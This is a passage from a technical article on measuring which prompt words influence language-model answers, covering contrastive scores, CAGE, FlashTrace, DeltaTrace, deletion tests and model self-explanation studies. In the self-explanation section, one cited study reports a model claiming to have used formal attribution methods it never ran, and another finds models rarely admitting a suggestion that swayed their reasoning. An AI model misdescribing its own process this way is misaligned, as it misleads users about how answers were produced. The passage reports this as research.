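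Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which ending is correct, so an explanation should give it a high score. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores were generally better at identifying such words than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the determining word was further from the target. Contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words the model would choose.

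A contrastive score can have the opposite sign from an ordinary one. In the conversation about humans and animals, the user asks for only a yes or no. Suppose that replacing this instruction with whitespace has the following made-up effects on the final answer.

| Answer | Probability with the instruction | Probability without it | Score, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 |
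| "Yes" | 0.39 | 0.10 | +1.36 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.60 | −4.09 |

The instruction makes both answers more probable and all other replies, taken together, less probable. Its ordinary score for "No" is +0.69, but its contrastive score is 0.69 − 1.36 = −0.67. "No" was three times as probable as "Yes" without the instruction, but is only about one and a half times as probable with it. So the instruction raises the probability of "No" while shifting the balance between the two answers towards "Yes". Someone who saw only the +0.69 could easily conclude that the instruction had helped to overturn the correct answer.

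The refinement prompt in the earlier example has a score of +2.48 for "No" and −0.88 for "Yes". Its contrastive score is therefore +3.36, which confirms that it moved the model from "Yes" to "No".

With contrastive scores, it also doesn't matter whether logits or log-probabilities are used. The two differ by the logarithm of the softmax total, which is the same for both answers and cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) therefore uses logits, subtracting each token's contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the target's.

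The main difficulty is choosing the foil. "Yes" is the natural choice for a yes-or-no question, but an open question has many possible answers, and each one gives a different explanation. Raw attention weights can't be used this way because they don't depend on the answer, so the subtraction would give zero for every token.

### Adding or averaging over a long answer

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a score based on it measures how much a prompt token changed the probability of that exact text. Dividing the score by the number of answer tokens gives the average effect per answer token.

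For a single answer, choosing between the sum and the average doesn't affect the ranking of prompt tokens, because averaging divides every token's score by the same number. The choice matters when comparing answers of different lengths. Suppose that removing a clause from a contract lowers the log-probability of a 10-token answer by 4 nats and that of a 200-token answer by 6 nats. The clause has a larger effect on the long answer when measured by the sum, but a much larger effect on the short answer when measured by the average (0.4 nats per token against 0.03).

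Neither figure shows where in the answer the effect occurs. The clause may affect only the token "30" in "30 days", while the other 199 tokens are introductions and polite phrases the model would have written anyway. The average is then tiny, although the clause determined the one fact the user asked for. A sum can also hide large effects that cancel out, for example if the clause raises the log-probability of one sentence by 5 nats and lowers that of another by 5 nats. Choosing the phrase of interest as the target and holding the rest of the answer fixed is often better.

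Aswal and Hudelot used both approaches. In their tests on graph puzzles, they used the sum because the number of scored tokens stayed the same throughout generation. In tasks where that number grew as the model filled in more text, they used a score that corrects for length, because a sum would have changed just from having more terms.

Explaining only the last token takes less work than explaining the whole answer, but it misses more of the relevant text. On HotpotQA, the method in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovered 38% of the relevant text when the target was the whole answer and 16% when it was only the last token.

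### Influence through written reasoning

The model's earlier words are an even bigger problem when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the prompt reads, "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens. Tom gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The model writes, "There are 3 × 4 = 12 pens, and 12 − 5 = 7", and then answers "7". The 4 in the prompt matters, but its score depends heavily on what we do with the reasoning. Here are three made-up results of replacing the 4 with a blank.

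| What we score | Probability with "4" | Probability without "4" | Score, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7", after the stored reasoning | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| The stored reasoning and "7" together | 0.20 | 0.002 | +4.61 |
| "7", after any reasoning the model might write | 0.98 | 0.10 | +2.28 |

The 4 seems irrelevant when the stored reasoning is held fixed, because the model's input already contains "12 − 5 = 7" just before the answer. Concluding that the 4 didn't matter would be another case of the self-attribution fallacy.

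Scoring the reasoning and the answer together corrects this, and DeltaTrace can do so while giving each prompt token a signed score. But each score then includes the token's effect on the wording of the reasoning. A request to "use short sentences" could get a high score because it makes that wording more probable, even if the model would have reached 7 without it.

The last row is closest to what most people mean by influence on the answer, but measuring it requires counting answers over many runs, which is far too slow to do for every word of a long prompt. CAGE and FlashTrace instead use the stored reasoning to estimate how credit for the answer should pass back through it to the prompt.

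### CAGE: following credit through a graph

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE usually works with sentences and can build on any of several attribution methods.

1. Use the base method to score the influence of all earlier sentences, in the prompt and in the output, on each sentence the model wrote.
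2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide the scores so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to one.
4. Start from the answer and pass its credit back from sentence to sentence until all of it reaches the prompt.

In the pen problem, suppose 80% of the influence on the answer comes from the reasoning sentence "There are 12 pens" and 20% comes directly from the prompt sentence "Tom gives away 5 pens". Suppose also that 90% of the influence on the reasoning sentence comes from "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and 10% from the sentence about giving pens away. The sentence about the boxes gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the credit for the answer, and the sentence about giving pens away gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. A method that counted only direct influence from the prompt would give the sentence about the boxes no credit.

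If the matrix A contains all the direct influences, the total influences are

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can influence only later ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on four Llama and Qwen models of three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured the percentage of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and base method. With sentence removal as the base method, the average for Qwen 3 4B rose from 19% to 44%. With Integrated Gradients on Qwen 3 8B, it stayed at 58%. The test assumes that all relevant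 sentences matter about equally, so a correct explanation would score worse if one of them mattered much more.

They also ran a deletion test, removing the highest-ranked sentences first. CAGE did better than its base methods in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets and two closely related measures. The average improvement was between 11% and 16%, although some differences were tiny. This is good evidence that passing credit through the reasoning helps find important parts of the prompt.

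CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show what made an answer less probable. If a sentence in the reasoning lowered the answer's probability, the graph has no link between the two, and whatever led the model to write that sentence gets no negative credit. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would make the results unstable, with signs flipping from one step to the next. Their own test supports this only weakly. On Qwen 3 8B with sentence removal, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 for the normal version of CAGE, 0.212 without the division in step 3, and 0.214 when they also kept negative scores, so most of the increase came from dropping the division.

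The division also has the drawback that the credit always adds up to one, however little the prompt contributed. If the model had learned an answer in training and would have given it after almost any prompt, CAGE would still distribute all the credit among the prompt's sentences.

### FlashTrace: treating the reasoning as one target

CAGE needs scores for every sentence the model wrote, and scoring each token separately would take much longer. Pan and colleagues developed FlashTrace to handle reasoning of thousands of tokens. In one example they give, Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments in a text. When the model reasoned before answering, the prompt's share of the attribution fell from 19% to 7%, and the share of relevant tokens in the top 10% of prompt tokens fell from 26% to 9%. A single example can't show how common this is, but we expect the same pattern wherever an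 answer mostly repeats the end of the reasoning.

FlashTrace saves time by explaining many tokens at once. In an attention head, an earlier token's value vector is the same for all the later tokens, and only the attention weights differ. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights first and do the slow vector calculation once. It then measures how much the combined vector for the tokens being explained would shrink without the earlier token's contribution, and counts any growth as zero.

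The method traces the answer back in several passes, which Pan and colleagues call hops:

1. Attribute the answer to everything before it, both prompt and reasoning.
2. Take the reasoning as a new target, giving each token the weight it received in the previous pass, and attribute it to everything before it.
3. Multiply the new scores by the share of the credit that had gone to the reasoning, and add the prompt's part to its earlier scores.

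Suppose the first pass gives 90% of the credit to the reasoning and 2% to the sentence about the boxes of pens. If the second pass gives that sentence 20% of the reasoning's credit, its total is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.20, or 20%. Some credit remains with the reasoning after the second pass, and further passes could trace that credit back too.

For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes, the fastest of the older methods tested, took more than 38 minutes.

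The evidence that FlashTrace gives better explanations is mixed. In chains of four variable assignments, it placed 75.5% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 25.3% for Information Flow Routes. But when Liang and colleagues ran both methods on the same kind of chain, counting only tokens in the passage itself, FlashTrace scored 68.3% and Information Flow Routes 70.1%. They were testing a rival method, but had no obvious reason to favour either of these two. The original gap seems to depend a lot on how the test was set up.

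The extra passes through the reasoning also made little difference in Pan and colleagues' own deletion test on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer.

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 0.146 |
| FlashTrace, first pass only | 0.127 |
| FlashTrace, one extra pass | 0.128 |
| FlashTrace, three extra passes | 0.133 |
| Tracing every reasoning token separately | 0.116 |

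This table doesn't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the extra pass significantly improves the results. A second measure, which also depends on the size of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. The extra pass moves credit from the reasoning to the prompt, as intended, but it seems to leave the order of the prompt tokens mostly unchanged, at least on these questions. FlashTrace's advantage over the older method here comes from treating the answer as one target.

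Other work suggests that tracing credit through several steps can help more when there are more steps to trace. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through conversations in which a model works as an agent over many turns. Its step-by-step tracing found the links between pieces of text more accurately than a single pass did. This held for every scoring method it tried, including one that only compares the meaning of the pieces. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends attribution to models that reason about images as well as text. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, its deletion score was 0.303, compared with 0.325 for FlashTrace.

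Pan and colleagues describe two weaknesses of FlashTrace. When many tokens each contribute a little evidence, the credit is spread thinly and important tokens can fall out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also get more credit than their meaning warrants. The researchers recommend treating the results as a rough guide to where the evidence is, and tracing tokens separately when precision matters.

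Like CAGE, FlashTrace gives no negative scores. If a model reasons at length before changing "Yes" to "No", either method could show that the first answer influenced the reasoning, but not whether that answer made the change more or less likely. To find that out, we would again have to count final answers over many runs, some with the first answer kept and some with it replaced.

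## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Different methods can give very different scores to the same words, and there are usually no known correct scores to check them against. Researchers call a set of scores faithful if it reflects what influenced the model, rather than what looks plausible to a person. An attribution map that highlights the notice clause of a lease would look convincing even if the model had ignored the clause and answered "30 days" because that notice period is common. To test whether the clause influenced the answer, researchers have to change the input and run the model again, and the result depends on which change they make.

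### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test checks whether the tokens with the highest scores are the ones the answer depends on.

1. Store the model's answer to the full prompt and compute its log-probability.
2. Rank the tokens by attribution score, highest first.
3. Mask the highest-ranked tokens and compute the log-probability of the same stored answer.
4. Mask the next group as well, and continue until every token is masked.
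5. Plot the results as a curve and measure the area under it.

With a good ranking, the log-probability falls early and the area is small. The insertion test instead starts with everything masked and reveals the highest-ranked tokens first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

In a made-up example, a model reads a lease with four clauses and answers "30 days". Ranking A orders the clauses notice, deposit, rent, pets, and ranking B orders them rent, pets, notice, deposit. The log-probabilities are rescaled so that the full lease scores 1 and a fully masked lease scores 0.

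| Clauses masked or revealed | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area | 0.225 | 0.613 | 0.800 | 0.400 |

Ranking A scores better on both tests because it puts the notice clause first. The tests can disagree when the prompt repeats information. If the lease stated the notice period twice, a ranking with one copy first and the other last would do well on insertion, because one copy is enough to make the answer probable. It would do badly on deletion, because the second copy would keep the answer probable until the end.

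Shilpika and colleagues also used a sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens and measures how much probability the answer loses. A small loss means that those tokens alone are enough to give the answer nearly the same probability as the full prompt does.

The test also has to measure the same thing as the scores. Nguyen recommends changing only the tokens that could receive credit, then scoring the original answer again.

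Step 3 requires a replacement for the masked tokens, as removal methods do when computing their scores. If a removal method and the test both use end-of-text markers, the method has already measured part of what the test will measure. Leave-one-out matches the test exactly at the first step because its top-ranked token is by definition the one whose masking lowers the answer's probability the most. A method that replaces tokens with plausible words measures a different change, so it may do worse in the comparison even if its scores are accurate for that change.

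Heavily masked prompts are also unusual inputs, so some of the drop in probability may come from the broken text rather than the missing information. A deletion test is therefore worth repeating with a second kind of mask to see whether the methods still rank in the same order.

### Tests with planted evidence

Researchers can also plant the evidence themselves, so they know in advance which tokens should rank highly. They hide a sentence such as "The code for Lisbon is 4821" in a long unrelated text, ask the model for the code, and check whether the sentence's tokens are among the highest-ranked. The usual measure is recall, the share of the planted tokens that appear in, say, the top 10% of the ranking. This test doesn't require masking.

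But the key marks the words a person would need to answer, and the model might not use all of them. It might only match "Lisbon" in the question to "Lisbon" in the text and copy the next number, and it might do the same if the sentence said that the code is *not* 4821. An accurate method would then give "The", "code" and "is" scores near zero, which would lower its recall.

The opposite error is to accept a method that isn't faithful to the model. A program that ranks sentences by how many words they share with the question would find the planted sentence without looking at the model. If masking the sentence changed the answer, that would show that the answer depended on it, but not how the model used it.

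A person's sense of what explains an answer is an even weaker standard for ordinary errors. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined whether attribution maps made it clear why a model had preferred a wrong token to the right one. For a substantial fraction of errors on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it found no clear explanation in the input scores or in a graph of influence through the model's internal states. The paper suggests that numerical errors may require analysis of single neurons. A map that gives its reader no clear explanation may still be faithful, because the cause may not be visible in the words.

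### Seven methods on Qwen3-8B

The October 2026 comparison by Liang and colleagues, cited in earlier sections, used both kinds of test. It covered 1,243 examples: 100 from each of ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks, 48 from HotpotQA, 100 from MATH and 95 from MoreHopQA. The seven methods were plain perturbation, ReAgent, Context Length Probing (which measures how predictions change as the model sees more of the text), Information Flow Routes, AttnLRP, FlashTrace and the researchers' own DeltaTrace.

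They reported two deletion scores, and lower is better for both. RISE is the area under the deletion curve described above. The program masks tokens in 20 steps and scores the full stored response, including its reasoning, after each step. It rescales the results to run from 1 to 0, clips values outside that range, and prevents the curve from rising once it has fallen.

MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring) also depends on the size of the scores. At each step, it compares the height of the curve with the share of positive attribution still unmasked, and adds the absolute difference to the height as a penalty. In the lease example, suppose a method with ranking A gives the clauses 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the credit. After the first step, 30% of the credit remains and the curve is at 0.25, so the penalty is 0.05. The final MAS is 0.25. If the method gave the clauses 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% in the same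 order, its RISE would still be 0.225, but its MAS would be 0.475 because it spread the credit too evenly.

The table compares DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, the strongest rival on most tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find the values of several keys, or several values of one key, in a text full of distractors.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
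|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.332 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.155 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.100 | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Eight values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.172 | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.118 | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| Four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 39.6% | 47.2% |
| Eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.605 | 7.7% | 13.6% |

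For the retrieval tasks, the last two columns give recall in the top 10% of tokens. For HotpotQA, they give the share of questions for which every supporting fact was in the top 30%.

DeltaTrace had the lowest (best) RISE of all seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. FlashTrace had a lower RISE than DeltaTrace on all three tasks with several keys, and a lower MAS on two of them. With eight keys, Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP also had a lower RISE than DeltaTrace.

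On those three tasks, however, DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence than FlashTrace, so the two kinds of test rank these methods in opposite order. The conflict is even sharper on HotpotQA, where AttnLRP found all the supporting facts for 87.5% of the questions, the best result of the seven methods, but had the worst RISE, at 0.155. (Its lead over DeltaTrace in finding facts was one question out of 48.) With eight keys, the recall of DeltaTrace and FlashTrace isn't very informative. A random tenth of the tokens would be expected to contain about 10% of the evidence, and DeltaTrace barely exceeded that while FlashTrace fell below it.

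DeltaTrace's developers ran this comparison themselves. The deletion test masks tokens with end-of-text markers, which DeltaTrace also uses as its reference, so the test ends with the same fully masked prompt that DeltaTrace compares with the original. But the developers took the test from FlashTrace's published materials, so they didn't pick the mask to suit their method, and DeltaTrace's lead in finding planted evidence doesn't depend on the mask. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 of 13 tasks and on MAS in 12. DeltaTrace is probably the better method for most of these tasks, but a comparison by another team with a different mask would be more convincing.

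Neither MAS nor RISE tests negative attributions well. MAS sets them to zero, while RISE uses them only to order the tokens. Masking a word that opposes the answer should make the answer more probable, but the program removes any such rise from the RISE curve.

### Does completeness matter?

DeltaTrace's scores add up exactly to a measured difference, but this is not evidence that they are faithful. Any set of scores can be given the correct total by adding the missing amount to one token. For example, a method that assigned the whole difference to the first word of every prompt would always have the correct total, but its scores would be useless.

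Incomplete scores can also be useful, as Nguyen found with Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model. The ranking beat random orders on 91% of targets in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The rank correlation between the size of the completeness error and the ranking's advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Larger errors went with slightly worse rankings, but the size of the error was a poor predictor of whether a particular ranking was good.

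However, the result doesn't show that the ranking is close to the best one. A ranking can be much worse than the best one and still beat a random order, and each test covered only 12 positions and five random orders.

### A limit on what complete methods can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that completeness can even be a drawback. Suppose someone wants to use attribution scores to infer how a model behaves near the real input, for example whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the output. If the attribution method is complete and linear, and the model could be any function from a sufficiently flexible class, no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's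 score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

Formally, the theorem concerns two probabilities. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the rule correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Each is taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

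$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit.

An example with a single input illustrates the idea behind the proof. Let the reference be 0 and the real input 1, and take two functions that both equal 0 at the reference and 2 at the real input. One rises steadily and continues to rise past 1. The other rises to 3 at 0.8 and is falling when the input reaches 1. By completeness, the input gets a score of +2 in both cases, but a small increase in the input raises the first function and lowers the second. In general, one can fix any behaviour near the real input and then change the function farther from that input to give the score any chosen value.

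The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that inputs can vary around their real values and the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the theorem for continuous inputs but expect it to hold for discrete inputs with enough possible values. The second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions, which can consist of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

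Even under the theorem, a complete score correctly describes the total difference from the reference. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, and for sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't establish whether training tends to produce models for which the scores are informative.

To test that last possibility, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing when used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, or to detect which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods could do better on tables but not on images. None of these experiments involved a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts.

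They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. This is often easy with a prompt. To see what would happen if "carefully" became "quickly", one can make that change and read off the new probability. Leave-one-out is a direct query of this kind, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because its scores generally don't add up to the total.

Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients isn't complete in practice on a mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there either. That is correct, but the main cause is that the router switches experts along the path, which doesn't make the scores any better at predicting changes.

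*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features individually fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups avoids the problem. This is another reason to score a phrase or a refinement prompt as one piece when its words depend on each other.

### When methods disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable.

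Much of this disagreement doesn't help show which method is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline, path and kind of perturbation. A gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, while a Shapley value averages over the removal of many combinations of words, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. The first things to check are whether both methods explain the same number (a logit or a log-probability, for instance) and whether they divide the text into the same pieces.

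Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods and found biases toward particular positions or kinds of token. The tests included artificial sequences of full stops and commas, which carry no meaning. If a method gives high scores to the end of a prompt regardless of content, a high score for the last sentence of a conversation is weak evidence that the sentence mattered. Scoring neutral text in the same position gives a useful comparison.

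### Stability under paraphrase

Paraphrasing a prompt should leave its explanation roughly unchanged. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested this with SHAP on BERT, an older text classifier. On a set of film reviews, paraphrasing lowered a measure of the explanations' consistency from 0.110 to 0.095. The measure fell by about 10% to 14% across the BERT tests, and explanations could shift even when the predicted label stayed the same.

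Attribution to whole turns can be less stable than attribution to shorter stretches of text. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tries to identify the turns and words that provide the evidence in conversations where a model ended up giving an unsafe response. Paraphrasing every user turn lowered its method's F1 score for finding the right turns from 61.9 to 46.9, but lowered the score for finding the right stretches of text only from 91.4 to 88.0.

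Attribution scores that change when a prompt is paraphrased aren't necessarily wrong. The paraphrase may change how the model arrives at its answer, and a faithful attribution would then change too. To check, we can remove the corresponding phrase from each version and measure the effect on the answer. If the scores differ but the effects are equal, the attribution method is at fault. If the effects also differ, the model is sensitive to the wording.

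Small changes to the model can also reorder tokens. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked tokens by attention in ten copies of a model with random noise added to their weights. For 88% of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order flipped more than 10% of the time, and for "not" and "bad" it flipped 40% of the time. After light fine-tuning, which alters the weights far less than the noise did, 14.5% of pairs were unstable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and attention is a poor measure of influence. It is still sensible to give little weight to the order of two neighbouring words with similar scores, especially when they form a phrase.

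### Checking scores inside the model

Direct interventions can test attributions to a model's internal activations as well as to its prompt. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models descriptions of moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small network to edit each model's activations so that the model would behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They then used Integrated Gradients to divide the effect among the edits at each token position, and switched off individual edits to measure how much each one contributed.

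For each response, the test compared scores with measured effects for the five highest-ranked edits and five random ones. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. The attribution therefore added information beyond edit size, but a high correlation is easier to get with a mix of top-ranked and random edits than with ten edits of similar rank.

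Many of the high-scoring positions were spaces, line breaks, punctuation marks or words in the question. These tokens have no relevant meaning of their own, but by the middle layers of the network their positions can hold information from elsewhere in the text. A planted-evidence test that marked only the suggestion as relevant would count these positions as errors.

The models rarely mentioned the suggestion in their reasoning, although it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for Gemma and 9.8 for DeepSeek. The researchers found explicit acknowledgements in at least 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from DeepSeek.

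### Suppressing a single word

The most direct test is to remove an influential word and check whether the model's answer changes. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed one such word per question and had the model generate its whole response again.

1. The model answers the question, writing out its reasoning.
2. The program removes each prompt word in turn and measures the change in the stored response's average log-probability per token. It ignores the sign, so words that support the response and words that oppose it both count as influential.
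3. Starting with the most influential word, the same model judges whether the response depends on that word. The first word that it calls unnecessary is selected.
4. The program sets the selected word's key and value vectors to zero in every layer, which removes most of the word's direct contribution while every other token keeps its position.
5. The model answers again.

In tests of Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 92.1% of questions yielded a word to suppress. Suppressing it changed the final answer in 23.0% of those questions. The answer went from wrong to right in 13.5%, from right to wrong in 4.6%, and from one wrong answer to another in the remaining 4.9%. The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, articles and negations.

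In the other 77% of cases the final answer stayed the same, so the word had influenced the response without deciding its conclusion.

Jiang and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing what to suppress.

| What the program suppressed | Accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% |
| The most influential word | 44.2% |
| The most influential word that the model called necessary | 71.7% |
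| The most influential word that the model called unnecessary | 81.2% |
| Another word that the model called unnecessary, at random | 75.6% |
| The least influential word that the model called unnecessary | 74.5% |
| All words on a fixed list of function words | 75.8% |

The second row is good evidence that leave-one-out finds words that matter, since losing just one of them lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points. The comparison among unnecessary words also supports this, because suppressing the most influential one changed accuracy the most.

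The first few rows are not quite consistent, though. On any question, the most influential word is one that the model labels either necessary or unnecessary. The errors in the second row should therefore be at most 47.1%, the total for the third and fourth rows, but they are 55.8%. The likely explanation is a rule, which the paper mentions only in passing, that keeps numbers out of the selection. Removing a number from a maths problem ruins the answer.

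The gain in accuracy is also less certain than the headline figure of 8.9 points suggests. When the researchers sampled responses at random instead of always taking the most probable token, accuracy rose by 5.5 points, from 74.1% to 79.6%. With Gemma-3-12B, only 15.9% of questions had a word to suppress, and accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Suppressing a word also doesn't remove it completely, because later words in the prompt already carry some of its information by the time the program zeroes its vectors.

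### Can models name the words that influence them?

A model can be wrong about which words mattered, although asking it would be much easier than computing an attribution. In one of two tests, Jiang and colleagues looked at single next-word predictions. They found words whose removal changed the most probable next word, marked them, and asked the model whether deleting the marked word would change it. The two Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of these words, depending on the dataset, and the two Gemma models did so for 10.7% to 46.4%.

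In one case, Qwen-3.5-4B's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Removing an "and" 17 words earlier lowered this to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%. The model attributed no effect to the "and". Such cases are errors, but the two candidates were close to begin with, so a fairly small effect was enough to change which one ranked first.

For whole responses, the models denied depending on 9.1% to 68.0% of the words that had a substantial measured influence. This is weaker evidence of ignorance because the question asked whether the response used the word's value or specific meaning, and the instructions said that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. A model could correctly answer "no" and still be sensitive to the word. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions were leading and that they didn't test neutral ones.

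Other checks also suggest that the judgements were based on meaning. Human annotators, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 largely agreed with the models' judgements, and using GPT-5.6 or Gemini as the judge raised Qwen's accuracy slightly further, to about 83%. An outside reader can evidently tell which words a maths problem doesn't need, so the method doesn't depend on a model having special access to its own workings.

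*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) tested self-knowledge more directly. In its benchmark, models predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change their answers, which part of a prompt had the most effect, and several other things about their own behaviour. The researchers checked the predictions by running the model on the original and edited prompts. They then subtracted the score of a predictor that always gives the most common or average result, because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases would be right 95% of the time by always saying "no change". The best of 18 models scored +0.147 out of a maximum of 1.

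One question was about two people doing a 360-piece puzzle and included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the instruction and answered "1" in all five runs. Asked which part of the prompt influenced its answer the most, it named the instruction, which was the part that looked most like an attempt to influence it. But removing the instruction changed none of the five answers, while removing the request to answer in hours changed all of them, mostly to "60".

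Zeng and colleagues used training to improve how well models predict their own behaviour, but models didn't consistently predict themselves better than other models did. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did. Successful predictions may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models respond rather than access to the model's own workings.

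Two other studies support this. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, the model that had produced the unsafe response scored an F1 of 35.6 at identifying the responsible turns, while the researchers' probe scored 63.6. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked three models to decide whether pairs of database records described the same thing and to give attribution scores for their decisions. None of them ran an attribution algorithm. Claude described a rule of thumb, ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal methods, and LLaMA-3.1-8B described different procedures for different records. Attribution scores that a model writes on request are generated text, so they need testing like any other explanation.

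### Influence from words that seem unrelated

People's intuitions about relevant words can be just as misleading. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, studied words that a model writes just before an answer and that seem to contain no evidence for it. In their example, the model continues the prompt "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and" with "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". They replaced the middle part with a paraphrase, "he studied the principle of", and measured how the log-odds of "relativity" changed.

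With LLaMA 2-7B, the paraphrases lowered the log-odds of the answer in every sample, and by more than 1 in 82.4% of them. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the log-odds fell by more than 1 in 52.9% of samples, fell by less in 35.3%, and rose slightly in 11.8%. The effect often remained when the researchers removed the evidence from the prompt by changing "Einstein's" to "Lily's". With LLaMA, the original wording still gave log-odds 2.24 higher than the paraphrase on average. With DeepSeek, the original wording gave higher log-odds in 58.8% of samples.

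Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may intentionally write such words to help it reach the answer, but their results can be explained without this. "Theory of relativity" is a more common phrase than "principle of relativity", so a model trained on ordinary text should assign "relativity" a higher probability after "theory of" than after "principle of", regardless of who gave the lecture. The selection of samples also favours the original wording, because they kept only cases in which LLaMA produced the answer after that wording, and didn't require the same of the paraphrases. There also seem to have been few samples, since all the percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which would fit a set of 17.

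The experiment is still a reason for caution when reading attribution maps. The researchers found the effect by rewording the text and running the model again. When they applied Integrated Gradients to these texts, the original words had a larger total score than the paraphrases, but no individual word stood out, and they reported learning nothing new from the maps.

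## The experiment on refinement prompts

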